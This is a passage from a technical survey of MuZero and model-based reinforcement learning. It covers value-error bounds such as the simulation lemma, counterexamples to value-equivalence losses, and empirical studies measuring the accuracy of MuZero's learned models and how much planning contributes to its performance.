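The first sum is the error from predicting the wrong next state. True values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so misplacing a probability of ε changes their average by at most ε/(1 − γ). The second sum is the error that was already in the values of the next states. If Δ is the largest value error in any state, this sum is at most Δ. Therefore

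Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ) + γΔ

and solving for Δ gives

Δ ≤ γε/(1 − γ)²

If the model also mispredicts rewards by up to ε_R, the bound grows by ε_R/(1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, values lie between 0 and 100. If the model misplaces 0.1% of the probability at each step (ε = 0.001), the value error is at most 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9. With ε = 0.01, the bound is 99, which barely limits how wrong the value can be.

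Part of this pessimism comes from the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, observe that it counts a fresh error of ε at every step, so the total can exceed all the probability there is. After t steps the environment and the model must still share at least (1 − ε)ᵗ of their probability. Using this overlap, and again with known rewards, they obtain

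Δ ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

| Error per step (ε) | Original bound | Bound of Lobel and Parr |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

No general bound can be lower, as an example shows. With a discount factor of 0.99, a charger that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 100. If a model wrongly predicts a 1% chance of permanent failure at each step, the charger's value in the model is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.99) = 50.3, and the value error equals the bound. The 1% error would be hard to notice in any single prediction, yet it cuts the value by about half.

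The lemma describes the worst case, in which the model's errors do not cancel, so the error in value is typically smaller. For example, the model of the junction has a total-variation error of 0.4 for "go" but no error in the value of "always go". Value equivalence makes use of this cancellation.

Another difficulty is that ε is the largest error in any state, and nobody can measure that from data. Luo and colleagues give a second version, in which the model error is an average over the data and a further term covers the difference between the evaluated policy and the behaviour policy. With rewards of at most 1, that term is

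2√2 · √ε_π / (1 − γ)²

where ε_π is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies in any state. At γ = 0.99 the term reaches 100 when ε_π is only 0.0000125. If the behaviour policy goes east 50% of the time, a policy that goes east 50.25% of the time already uses up the whole bound. Planners often work with policies that differ much more than this, so the lemma cannot explain their success.

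### From wrong values to wrong plans

The simulation lemma compares one policy in two worlds. A planner compares many policies in one world, the model, and then runs its choice in the other. Let π* be the best policy in the environment and π̂ the best in the model. The loss from acting on the model is

V(π*) − V(π̂) = [V(π*) − V̂(π*)] + [V̂(π*) − V̂(π̂)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)]

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because π̂ is the best policy in the model. Each of the other brackets is an evaluation error. If the evaluation error is at most Δ for every policy under consideration, the loss is at most 2Δ. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, Lobel and Parr's bound limits the loss to about 18 on values of up to 100.

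In the corridor, going east is worth 1.458 and going west 0.9, a difference of 0.558. If the model's estimate of each value is off by less than half that difference, 0.279, the robot will still go east. If the estimate for east is 0.3 too low and the estimate for west is 0.3 too high, they become 1.158 and 1.2, so the robot goes west and loses 0.558.

Neither π* nor π̂ has to resemble the behaviour policy. If the corridor robot has only ever walked west, its model can predict the value of walking west perfectly and still assign 0 or 10 to walking east. With a prediction of 0 the robot misses the better exit, and with 10 it heads east for a reward that doesn't exist. The latter is model exploitation, and it is more likely than you would expect from the model's average error, because the planner picks π̂ for its high predicted value.

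The planner also affects which policies the model must evaluate accurately. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) analyzes a simple planner that tries each action once and then follows a fixed rollout policy, often a random one. The model needs accurate values only for the rollout policy, but it needs them in the states the resulting plan reaches and in the states reached by the policy the plan is compared with, such as the best one. The drawback is that, when the rollout policy is random, the planner judges each action as if the agent would act randomly afterward.

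### Compounding error

During a rollout, the model receives its own predictions as input. *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model* (Asadi, Kim and colleagues, 2019) explains compounding error as the interaction of two errors: the model is imperfect, and from the second step onward its input is already wrong. For example, a corridor model that predicts position as a decimal might put the robot at 3.1 when it is in cell 3. The training data contain only whole cells, so they don't directly show what should follow 3.1.

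The simulation lemma seems to rule out dramatic failures of this kind when one-step errors are small in total variation. *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, 2024) suggests that practitioners usually minimise the wrong error, since most deep-learning models are trained to reduce the distance between the predicted and the real next state. If the real next state is 3 and the model predicts 3.1, the distance is only 0.1, but the total-variation error is 1, the maximum, because the model gives the real state no probability.

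A small distance is enough if nearby states have similar values in the model. Jiang states this as a smoothness condition with a constant L:

|V̂(s) − V̂(s̃)| ≤ L‖s − s̃‖

This is plausible along an open corridor. But if a glass partition separates cells 4 and 5, positions just west and just east of the glass can have very different values despite being close together, so L must be very large.

Asadi and colleagues avoid feeding predictions back into the model by training a separate function for each number of steps ahead. Each function takes the real current state and the whole sequence of actions. Suppose every prediction has an error e. For a five-step plan, their bound for an ordinary one-step model is proportional to 4e + 3e + 2e + e = 10e, because an early error affects every later reward. For the multi-step model, it is proportional to 4e. The comparison assumes that predicting four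 steps ahead is about as accurate as predicting one, but Luo and colleagues point out that predicting further ahead may be harder. In Asadi and colleagues' experiments on three standard control tasks, with up to eight steps of lookahead, agents using the multi-step model did as well as or better than those using the one-step model.

Talvitie keeps the one-step model and trains it to recover from its own mistakes. The model and the environment start in the same state and receive the same actions. At each step, the model learns to predict the next real state from its own previous prediction. If the robot walks east from cell 2 and the model puts it at 3.1, the next training example teaches the model that a step east from 3.1 leads to cell 4. When the environment is deterministic and the actions do not depend on the current state, the error of these predictions bounds the value error more tightly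 than ordinary one-step error does. Neither condition can simply be dropped. On a slippery floor, for example, the real robot may slip while the simulated one does not, and the model would learn to turn one chance outcome into another.

The reward function also needs to be trained on the model's predicted states. In Talvitie's example, a simplified shooting game, the model predicts each pixel from a small patch around it. The patch does not reach the bullet under a target, so the model predicts faulty explosions that never occur in the game. A reward function that is perfect on real images may assign any reward to these predictions. Talvitie instead trains the reward function to give each predicted state the reward that the environment gave at the same step. Under the same two conditions, the value error is then at most the discounted sum of the differences between the predicted and actual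 rewards, whatever the predicted states look like. In his experiments, this could make planning with a flawed model work in cases where even the perfect reward function led to complete failure.

MuZero's five-step unrolling resembles this method, since it also trains the model on its own predictions. However, MuZero chooses actions using a search that depends on the current state, and its environments may involve chance, so Talvitie's guarantee doesn't directly apply.

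### Counterexamples to the MuZero loss

Jiang shows that comparing predicted and observed rewards along recorded actions can select the wrong model. His version of the MuZero loss measures only reward prediction errors, through the end of each episode. Suppose a robot steps through a revolving door and arrives in room A or room C with equal probability, regardless of its actions. In room A, the west door gives a reward of 1 and the east door gives 0. In room C, the rewards are reversed. The data come from a robot that chooses doors at random.

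The true model draws a room at random, and half the time the recorded action would earn a different reward in that room than it did in the data, so the model's expected squared error is 1/2. A false model sends the robot to an imaginary room B, where either door gives 1/2. This prediction is always off by 1/2, so its squared error is 1/4. More data will not help, because the false model has the lower loss on average.

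A robot that looks around before choosing a door always gets a reward of 1, but the false model predicts 1/2. If the robot could take a guaranteed reward of 0.7 instead of entering the revolving door, a planner using the false model would wrongly choose the 0.7.

The error depends on the training data. If the recorded robot usually picks the right door, most of its steps west happen in room A and most of its steps east in room C. The false model then learns a reward near 1 for either door and values the revolving door about correctly. But it also predicts nearly 1 for a robot that always goes west, when that robot actually averages 1/2. In both cases, the model is wrong because it uses one state for outcomes that require different actions.

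Jiang's other counterexample is deterministic. In the true environment, only the last of H actions affects the reward, which is 1 for west and 0 for east. A false model agrees except that it predicts a reward of 100 for a run that goes east at every step. If each action in the data was chosen by coin toss, a run exposes the error only when all H actions are east. For H = 20, that happens about once in a million runs. A planner using this model would go east at every step and receive a reward of 0.

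The data in this example are not sparse by the usual standard, since half the recorded actions at every stage are east. Maximum likelihood would need far fewer runs, because it also checks the predicted next states, which the false model gets wrong too. The reward loss needs data on whole sequences of actions, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. MuZero unrolls only five steps, which limits the problem, but predictions farther ahead are not directly checked. Jiang grants that one could blame this definition of good data rather than the loss. He also notes that the example fails if the data must cover the states that the policy would reach in the false model.

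Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, trace such failures to a variance term. They call a loss uncalibrated if minimising it can select a wrong solution even when a right one is available. For a model that draws its next state at random, they show that

expected loss = error in the average value + variance of the model's own predicted values

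so a model can lower its loss by becoming less random than the environment. The revolving door shows the same effect. Of the true model's loss of 1/2, half is noise in the real rewards, which no model can remove, and half is the variance of the model's own predictions. The false model avoids the second half.

Voelcker and colleagues estimate this variance by drawing several predictions from the model, then subtract the estimate from the loss. This corrects how the model is learned, but not how values are learned. When the real robot lands in room A and the simulated one in room C, the loss pushes the value of C toward the outcome observed in A. Even the corrected loss ensures only that the average value over the possible next states is right, while planning requires the right value for each state. Voelcker and colleagues therefore recommend training the value function separately, with ordinary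 targets on real states.

The original MuZero doesn't have the variance problem because its model is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues also prove that a deterministic latent model can predict the average next value in a stochastic environment. If the states form a continuum and values vary smoothly over it, some state has exactly the average value, and the model can predict that state. The proof covers one step and shows only that such a model exists, not that training will find it. The result is consistent with Jiang's example, where Room B has the right value for the robot that chooses doors at random but the wrong value for the robot that looks first. A model can therefore be value equivalent for the policy that collected the data and still prevent the planner from finding the better policy.

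The practical effect of the correction varies. On 1,000 small random MDPs, the corrected losses gave the lowest value errors except where the environment was almost deterministic. Correcting the MuZero-style loss clearly improved performance on simulated humanoid robots but made little difference on simulated dogs. Stochastic models did better than deterministic ones on the dog tasks, even though the simulator itself is deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues attribute this to randomness making it harder for the value function to exploit the model's errors.

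### A guarantee in linear control

Jiang's counterexamples show that the MuZero loss can fail, not that it must. Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, prove that a MuZero-style method succeeds on a classical family of control problems:

x_{t+1} = Ax_t + Bu_t + noise
y_t = Cx_t + noise
cost = x_tᵀQx_t + u_tᵀRu_t

The state x changes linearly. The controller receives only a noisy measurement y and chooses the control u to keep the average cost low. The method is not given A, B, C or Q. It learns a latent state and its dynamics by predicting costs summed over several steps, without reconstructing the measurements, and then computes the best controller for the learned model.

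After T steps of data from random controls, the resulting controller's average cost exceeds the optimum by at most a constant divided by T, up to logarithmic factors and with high probability. This is a stronger guarantee than a bound on prediction error.

The revolving-door failure does not arise here, even though the problem contains noise. In linear quadratic control, noise adds a constant to the expected cost and doesn't change which controller is best, so a planner can use a model that predicts only the average next state. Random controls also push the system in every direction, so rare action sequences are not a difficulty. The theorem also assumes that the system settles down by itself, that the controls can influence every part of the state, and that every part of the state eventually affects both the measurements and the costs.

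The proof also revealed a weakness in learning from costs alone. Suppose the state is a single number, each step multiplies it by 0.9 and adds the control, and the cost depends on the state's square. From a state of 3 with no control, the true next state is 2.7. A model that predicts −2.7 gets the same cost, so one-step training does not penalize the flipped sign. If the next control is −2, the true state becomes 0.9 × 2.7 − 2 = 0.43, with a squared value of 0.18. The model flips the sign again and predicts 4.43, with a squared value of 19.6.

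Tian, Zhang and colleagues call this coordinate misalignment. They correct it with an extra regression that matches each predicted latent state to the one computed from the next real measurements. MuZero has no such regression, but it unrolls its model for several steps during training, and in the example above a second step is enough to reveal the error. The theorem does not cover multi-step training, because repeated use of the dynamics makes the loss much harder to analyze. It also assumes regressions with exact solutions in place of MuZero's neural networks. It therefore shows that predicting costs can be a sound way to learn a model, but does not guarantee that MuZero's own training will find a good one.

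## How accurate is the model that MuZero learns?

Minimising MuZero's loss guarantees little about the resulting model, so several groups have trained MuZero agents and measured how accurate their models are. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) compares the model's predicted rewards with those the environment gives. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (De Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) compares predicted latent states with those computed from real observations. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (Guei, Ju and colleagues, 2024) turns latent states back into pictures of the board or screen.

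All of these agents are much smaller than the original MuZero, which had 16 blocks of layers and trained for a million steps. Guei and colleagues used two or three blocks and 60,000 steps.

| Study | Tasks | Agents | Size of the model | Steps unrolled in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Cart Pole, Lunar Lander | 30 per task | latent states of 8 and 10 numbers | 10 |
| He and colleagues | Breakout | 20 | image network | 5 |
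| De Vries and colleagues | MountainCar | 10 per variant | latent states of 4 or 8 numbers | 3 |
| Guei and colleagues | 9×9 Go, Gomoku, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Pong | one main agent per game | 2 or 3 blocks | 5 |

### Predicted and actual rewards

He and colleagues start the environment and the model in the same state and give both the same H actions. They add up the rewards u that the environment gives and the rewards r that the model predicts:

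v = u_{t+1} + γu_{t+2} + … + γᴴ⁻¹u_{t+H}
v̂ = r¹ + γr² + … + γᴴ⁻¹rᴴ

The value prediction error is |v − v̂|. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, four steps east from cell 2 bring rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 2, so v = 1.458. If the model predicts 0, 0, 0.1 and 1.7, then v̂ = 1.320 and the error is 0.138.

To get the error for a policy, they average v − v̂ over the action sequences the policy would produce, then take the absolute value. If the model overestimates the value of one sequence by 0.2 and underestimates that of an equally likely one by 0.2, the error for the policy is zero. This matches the definition of value equivalence, which also lets errors cancel. However, the measure leaves out the learned value that MuZero's search adds at the end of each branch. It therefore tests the representation and dynamics functions but not the whole estimate that the search uses.

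The agents had to balance a pole on a moving cart (Cart Pole), land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) or break bricks with a bouncing ball (Breakout). He and colleagues saved each agent at several points in training and first tested its model on its behaviour policy, which was collecting the training data. Predictions one or a few steps ahead were highly accurate, but the error grew steadily up to the longest horizon in this test, which was 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout. Training had unrolled the models exactly that far, so these errors were within the range the models were trained to predict. He and colleagues conclude that the models are not fully value equivalent even for the policy that produced their data.

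Some of this growth comes from adding up the errors at each step. If a model overrates every reward by 0.01, its total is about 0.1 too high after ten steps, even if its latent states don't deteriorate. The average error also doesn't measure how often the model's errors change the agent's choice.

Low errors can also be misleading. In Cart Pole, the agent earns 1 point for every step on which the pole stays up. A well-trained agent rarely drops it, so a model that always predicted a reward of 1 would predict that agent's rewards almost perfectly without representing the pole at all. He and colleagues saw errors fall toward the end of training and suggest that this may be because the policy had converged. They caution against comparing errors across training, because the agent visits different states as it improves.

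All three tasks are deterministic, which suits MuZero's deterministic model. The results may be too favorable for environments with chance events.

### Actions the agent seldom takes

A planner has to judge actions that the agent would not normally take, so He and colleagues tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four actions in the other two tasks. Cart Pole has two actions and Lunar Lander has four, so each has 256 sequences per state. For each state, they ranked the sequences by how likely the behaviour policy was to choose them, then averaged the errors at each rank.

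The model's error was larger for less likely action sequences. This held in all three tasks and throughout training, and seemed to become clearer as training went on. He and colleagues suggest that this was because the behaviour policy was becoming more deterministic, which would leave fewer examples of other actions. One would expect larger errors on unlikely sequences from a model trained only on actions the agent took.

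A sensible policy would avoid many of these sequences, such as pushing the cart the same way eight times. If the model predicts that the pole falls on the sixth push when it actually falls on the eighth, the error is large but harmless, because the planner won't choose that sequence anyway. Errors are dangerous when the model overrates a bad sequence, but absolute error doesn't distinguish these two cases.

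In another experiment, with more realistic policies, He and colleagues used the model from one point in an agent's training to evaluate the behaviour policy from another point. Each model was most accurate for the policy from the same point in training. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, early models made large errors when evaluating the later, better policies. The effect was weaker in Breakout, where five steps may be too few for different policies to earn noticeably different rewards. With a horizon of 50 steps, the errors were much larger in all three tasks and the mismatch between models and policies was more pronounced. No model had trained on unrolls that long, so the 50-step result is better evidence about extrapolation than about an ordinary search.

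This limits what an agent can gain from planning before it collects more data, because searching deeper in the same model won't reveal a better policy that the model underrates. But MuZero can improve gradually by finding a slightly better policy, gathering data with it, retraining the model and searching again. For this to work, the model needs to be accurate about policies close to the current one, where He and colleagues found the smallest errors.

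### Two latent states for one situation

In MountainCar, a car with a weak engine must rock back and forth to get out of a valley. De Vries and colleagues took a successful run and drew two paths through the latent space. The function h encoded the first path from the real observations, and g predicted the second from the starting position and the actions. The researchers used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce the four latent dimensions to the three in which the points vary most.

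In different experiments, de Vries and colleagues repeatedly found that the states predicted by the dynamics function g lay in a completely different region of latent space from the states encoded by the representation function h.

The encoded states were still well organized. A MountainCar state consists of a position and a speed, and the plot of h's outputs largely recovered this two-dimensional grid, bent and stretched, although MuZero had never trained to predict either quantity. The latent space also reflected value, placing states far apart when they had nearly the same position and speed but very different values. Such states can exist because the car cannot get from one to the other directly.

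MuZero's loss requires only that the vectors from h and g lead to the right predictions, so a difference between them doesn't prove that the model is bad. But what g learns about leaving cell 3 of the corridor from h's encoding may not apply to g's own encoding of that cell, so the network may have to learn the same corridor twice. De Vries and colleagues suspect that this wastes some of MuZero's ability to generalize.

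Such a mismatch can arise from the coordinate misalignment that Tian and colleagues found in linear control. In their setting, predicting several steps ahead should remove the misalignment, but the MountainCar agents trained on three-step unrolls and their paths still diverged. This is probably because a neural network, unlike a linear model, can follow one rule in the region where h's outputs lie and another in the region where g's outputs lie.

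De Vries and colleagues tested whether the divergence affected the agents' decisions by "blindfolding" them, so that they got a real observation only every so many steps and had to rely on their models in between. All the agents still solved MountainCar with one observation every ten steps, more than three times the number of steps their models were unrolled in training. Performance began to fall when observations were less frequent. This test is more informative about planning than the plots because it measures what the agent can still do with the predicted states. However, each variant was run only once, on a very simple task.

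One variant continued to solve the task with observations up to 200 steps apart. Since an episode lasts at most 200 steps, that agent needed to see only the starting position. It had four-number latent states and an extra term in its loss:

lᶜ = Σₖ ‖h(o_{t+k}) − sᵏ‖²

This term, which de Vries and colleagues call contrastive regularization, pulls each predicted latent state toward the encoding of the real observation. It adjusts only the predictions, because if it also adjusted the encodings, the network could satisfy it by encoding every observation alike. They also tried a decoder trained to reproduce the observation from the predicted latent state. Both additions brought the two paths closer together and sped up learning in MountainCar, though ordinary MuZero reached the same final performance. Neither gave a consistent benefit in Cart Pole. They think this is because Cart Pole gives a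 reward at every step, while rewards in MountainCar are rare and the network has little else to learn from.

The Cart Pole results also show roughly how much performance MuZero loses by planning with a learned model. An AlphaZero-style agent that searched with the true dynamics solved the task consistently, while MuZero solved it about 75% of the time. MuZero's figure is an average over several unroll lengths and latent sizes, some of which may have been poor choices.

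### Turning latent states into pictures

Guei and colleagues wanted to see what the latent states contain. They added a decoder, a network that takes a latent state and produces the board or the screen, and trained it together with the rest of MuZero:

L = L_MuZero + λ_d L_d + λ_c L_c

L_d measures how far the decoded images are from the real ones, at the current step and at each of the five unrolled steps. L_c is a consistency loss, which serves the same purpose as the contrastive term above. For the board games, Guei and colleagues used λ_d = 1 and no consistency loss. For Atari, they raised λ_d to 25 to make the network learn the more complicated images, and set λ_c to 1.

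They then decoded latent states after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps of unrolling along the moves of recorded games. For comparison, they encoded the real observation from each of those later moments and decoded it without unrolling.

| Game | Decoded from a real observation | Decoded after unrolling |
|---|---|---|
| 9×9 Go | stones mostly correct | clear for a few steps, blurred at 20 |
| Gomoku | some blurred stones in the wrong places | clear for a few steps, blurred at 20 |
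| Breakout | ball missing | paddle, bricks and score can blur |
| Ms. Pac-Man | moving figures unclear | Pac-Man, ghosts and score can blur |
| Pong | ball visible but blurred | ball and score can blur |

In the Atari games, the decoded pictures contained more mistakes the further the model ran, especially in small and moving objects. Guei and colleagues also unrolled whole games from the opening position and used PCA to compare the decoded pictures with the real ones. In Go and Gomoku, the decoded path stayed close to the real one despite some mistakes. In Atari, the two paths stayed close only when the model restarted from a real observation five steps earlier.

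Guei and colleagues attribute the Atari result partly to training, which unrolled only five steps. The board-game models also trained on five steps, so their main explanation for the difference is visual complexity. In Gomoku, where players try to place five stones in a row, each move only adds one stone to the board. In Ms. Pac-Man, several figures move at once and the picture contains much more detail. The games also differed in network size and loss weights, so the comparison doesn't isolate complexity as the cause. It does fit Schrittwieser and colleagues' guess in the original MuZero paper that longer searches helped less in Atari than in Go because the Atari models were less accurate.

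In every game, the model's accuracy depended on how familiar the position was. When Guei and colleagues gave the final network positions from the beginning of training, which it no longer encountered in its own play, the decoder showed stones that weren't there and left out bricks, ghosts and balls. Errors in the latent states and predictions were also generally larger on these positions. This agrees with what He and colleagues found, although their finding was about unlikely actions rather than unfamiliar positions.

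### What a blurred picture means

The decoded Breakout picture is a poor guide to what the model has represented. It shows no ball, yet the agent scored about 359 points, which requires returning the ball many times. MuZero chooses its moves entirely from latent states, so those states must contain the ball's position in some form. The ball covers only a few of the image's 9,216 pixels, so drawing it would do little to reduce the decoder's error over the whole picture.

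Guei and colleagues also trained Breakout agents with different loss weights. With the decoder weight λ_d at 1 or 15, the decoded pictures were mostly wrong, and at 25 or 35 they were substantially better. Among the agents trained with the consistency loss, the two with worse pictures scored 384 and 382, and the two with better pictures both scored 359. In Go, the highest-rated agent had the lowest decoder weight, at which the decoder misplaced stones. These differences between individual training runs are too small to show that bad pictures help, but they make it unlikely that how clear the pictures are is closely tied to how well the agent plays.

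Guei and colleagues trained the decoder jointly with the other networks, so its loss pushes h and g to keep details that the rewards alone would not require. Clear pictures from this decoder are therefore evidence about a MuZero trained to produce pictures, and ordinary MuZero may well discard more detail. Training a decoder afterward, with the other networks frozen, would leave the model unchanged, but a blurred picture would still be ambiguous.

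The additions did not obviously change how well the agents played. In Go, the agent with a decoder was rated 89 Elo points above the one without, equivalent to winning about 62% of games between them. In Atari, the agent with a decoder scored higher in Ms. Pac-Man (4,529 against 3,733) and slightly lower in Breakout and Pong. The Atari agents without a decoder still used the consistency loss, so these scores show the effect of adding a decoder to an already modified MuZero. Agents with similar scores may also have learned different models, since different latent states can support the same moves.

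### Illegal moves and finished games

Below the root of the search tree, MuZero's network has to learn which moves to exclude as illegal. Guei and colleagues decoded the nodes of a Gomoku search tree and found one in which a player had placed a stone on an occupied point, so this small model had not fully learned to exclude illegal moves. The decoded image of the illegal position was blurred, while those of legal positions were clear. An illegal move has no correct next board and never appears in the training data, so the blur mainly shows that the model is outside the range of its training data.

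The search tree also continued past the end of the game. In one branch, White completed five in a row after Black had already won. The picture was blurred, but the predicted value still favored Black, and it was even higher for Black at the deeper nodes than at the winning position.

To check this more widely, Guei and colleagues took 500 recent Gomoku games, unrolled the model to the end of each and then continued for up to 100 more steps. The predicted value stayed close to the real result for about ten steps past the end, twice as far as the model had unrolled in training, and then became less accurate. This is also the clearest case of the model producing a useful value alongside a meaningless picture. Searches contain more of these impossible positions past the end of the game as the game nears its end and as the tree grows, so it matters that their values stay accurate for a while.

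### Errors in the predicted values

Guei and colleagues also measured values directly, comparing the value predicted after unrolling with the value the network computes from the real position in 500 recent and 500 early games. The error generally grew with the length of the unroll, and more slowly in board games than in Atari. In some games, such as Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man, it leveled off after roughly 100 steps. This comparison tests only whether the network's predictions are consistent with each other. If the network wrongly predicts that Black is winning, and gives the same value after unrolling as it does from the real position, the measured error is zero. The comparison with real rewards by He and colleagues does not have this weakness, though it covers only a few steps.

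Some errors matter less than their size suggests. In Pong, the reward error spiked regularly because the model predicted points at slightly the wrong time. If a point arrives at step 10 and the model predicts it at step 11, the reward is off by a full point at both steps. But with the usual Atari discount of 0.997 per step, the point's discounted value at the start changes only from about 0.973 to 0.970, which will rarely affect the choice of action.

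MuZero's search also averages the values of many nodes, so Guei and colleagues tested averages of 15 and 30 successive predictions. In Go the averages were much more accurate than single predictions, probably because the model overrated some positions and underrated others, so the errors partly canceled out. In Gomoku the error leveled off at around 0.2, on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss is −1. In Pong averaging made almost no difference, which suggests that the model's errors mostly had the same sign.

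Guei and colleagues use these results to explain how MuZero can play well with an inaccurate model. They model the search as a repeated choice between actions, each with a true value plus some error. If every action's average error shrinks to zero as the search continues, the search still converges on the best action. The argument is sound if the errors do shrink this way, but their evidence for that assumption comes from the moves of recorded games. A real search is open to model exploitation, and averaging more predictions from an overrated branch does not help if they are all too high.

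## How much of MuZero's strength comes from planning with its model?

MuZero plays well even though its model becomes less accurate the further ahead it predicts and the less familiar the actions are, which raises the question of how much the agent depends on planning with that model. MuZero uses the same search to produce targets for its policy network, to pick the moves that generate its training data, and to pick its moves in the final test. Researchers can measure what each use contributes by removing it and keeping the others.

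### Longer searches after training

Schrittwieser and colleagues took fully trained agents and changed only the length of the search. They had trained their Go network with searches of 800 simulations, which took about 0.1 seconds each. MuZero matched AlphaZero, which searches with the exact rules, even with up to 10 seconds per move, a hundred times as long as in training. This is strong evidence that a learned model can support deep planning. However, the test compared two complete agents with different networks, so a better value function in MuZero could have hidden some errors in its model.

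Longer searches helped much less in Atari. The agents had trained with 50 simulations per search, and their mean score across the 57 games rose until about 100 simulations, then leveled off and fell slightly in much longer searches. MuZero still played well with a single simulation, when the policy network alone chooses the move.

Search may still have contributed a lot, mostly during training, because the policy network is trained to match the search's results. A network that fitted those targets perfectly would already choose actions as a 50-simulation search does, without searching at test time.

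Schrittwieser and colleagues also replaced MuZero's training objective with Q-learning, a model-free method that learns the value of each action directly, and tested the new agent on Ms. Pac-Man. They kept the network size and amount of training the same. The new agent matched the final score of R2D2, the previous record holder, but learned more slowly than MuZero and finished far below it. Because this agent never searched during training or testing, the comparison cannot separate the effects of the three uses of planning.

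### Removing one use at a time

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, 2020) separated them by training five variants of MuZero on eight tasks, with ten runs each. Two tasks were the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Hero. Minipacman is a toy version of Ms. Pac-Man with changing mazes, and Sokoban is a puzzle in which one wrong push of a box can make a solution impossible. The others were 9×9 Go and three simulated control tasks: swinging up a double pendulum (Acrobot), making a cheetah run and making a humanoid stand.

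The weakest variant, One-Step, computes its policy targets by looking only one step ahead in the model. It chooses moves from the policy network, without search. Each of the other variants adds full search for one more purpose. On the scale below, 0% is an untrained network and 100% is full MuZero.

| Variant | Policy targets | Moves in training | Moves in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
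| One-Step | one step ahead | policy network | policy network | 46.7% |
| Learn | full search | policy network | policy network | 68.5% |
| Data | one step ahead | full search | policy network | 66.7% |
| Learn+Data | full search | full search | policy network | 90.3% |
| Full MuZero | full search | full search | full search | 100% |

Better targets and better data each added about 20 points alone and 44 together. Search at test time added the last 10. About four-fifths of the gain over One-Step therefore came from search during training. One-Step still uses its model to look one step ahead, so its 46.7% is not a model-free score, although Hamrick and colleagues note that a model-free method could in principle do the same thing.

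The medians conceal large differences between tasks, listed here from the lowest Learn+Data score to the highest:

| Task | Data | Learn | Learn+Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 27.7% | −0.1% | 32.6% |
| 9×9 Go | 34.5% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Humanoid | 86.2% | 77.3% | 87.7% |
| Sokoban | 0.0% | 69.4% | 88.1% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 57.7% | 46.0% | 92.5% |
| Cheetah | 75.7% | 88.8% | 94.8% |
| Minipacman | 104.9% | 67.6% | 96.8% |
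| Hero | 109.4% | 91.9% | 100.3% |

Searching for good moves did not help in Sokoban when the training targets were based on looking only one step ahead. In Acrobot, where rewards are rare, the Learn variant had good targets but used the policy network to choose moves, and it failed to earn rewards. The model was part of the problem, because this variant began to earn rewards when Hamrick and colleagues also trained the model to predict observations. Otherwise, the extra training changed final scores little in the five tasks where they tried it.

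Search at test time was crucial in only two tasks, Acrobot and Go. The Acrobot agent scored 620 with search and 203 without it. The Go agent won 72% of its games against Pachi, a program of strong amateur level, but only 40% when it played from the policy network alone. The normalized scale can understate how much search improves reliability. In Sokoban, search raised the share of solved puzzles from 85% to 97%, which eliminated four-fifths of the failures.

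### How much search does learning need?

Since search matters most during training, Hamrick and colleagues varied how thorough the training search was and then tested the policy network alone. Limiting the search tree to two steps made little difference in most tasks, and performance remained reasonable even in Sokoban and Go. Deeper trees helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pac-Man, but lowered scores in Minipacman, where the rank correlation between depth and score was −0.88.

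They also tested a simpler search that weighed values against visit counts only for the first action, rather than at every node, and drew later actions from the policy prior. They detected no effect in any task except perhaps Go, where the evidence was weak. Most of these policies could therefore have learned from a much simpler planner than MuZero's.

More simulations per search improved learning in every task, but too many made it worse in several. In Ms. Pac-Man, an agent learned well with only two simulations per search. Schrittwieser and colleagues had already found that six per move were enough for effective learning in that game, although six are too few to try all eight possible actions.

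The result with two simulations depends on a change to the training targets. After two simulations, an action's share of the visits can only be 0, ½ or 1, which is a crude target. Hamrick and colleagues therefore replaced visit counts with each action's prior probability multiplied by an exponential function of its value in the search.

All these scores were measured after a large, fixed amount of training. Hamrick and colleagues did not test Reanalyse, and search could matter more when experience is scarce.

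### Better models and unfamiliar mazes

A trained agent might gain little from search in the test because its model is poor. Hamrick and colleagues checked this on every task except Go by replacing the learned model with the exact simulator and keeping the learned policy and value networks.

With the learned model, the usual search scored 7.4 points more than no search. Lengthening the search to 625 simulations gave a median score 4.7 points lower than the usual search. Longer searches raised scores in Acrobot and Sokoban but lowered them in Minipacman. When the simulator replaced the learned model, searches of 25, 125 and 625 simulations raised the median by only about 2 points over the usual search. The score in Ms. Pac-Man more than doubled, but the simulator also gave the search information that the agent could not see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. A better model alone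 would therefore not have improved play much on most of these tasks.

A model should be more useful in situations the policy hasn't learned to handle. To create such situations, Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on only 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new mazes with the same goal. Some of the new mazes came from the same random generator as the training mazes, and another was made by hand with a different layout.

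Searching with the learned model improved scores very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which they dropped sharply. Searching with the simulator gave higher scores, especially for agents that had seen few mazes. But these scores leveled off far below those of agents trained on the test mazes, and began to fall at 3,125 simulations. Since the simulator makes no errors, this decline must come from the learned policy and value networks that guide the search.

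Hamrick and colleagues conclude that search in model-based agents cannot make up for policy and value networks that don't generalize to a new situation, and that it is unclear what the model adds when the networks do generalize. The argument is strongest for tasks like Minipacman and weakest for Go, where search at test time improved performance substantially.

### Search without the policy prior

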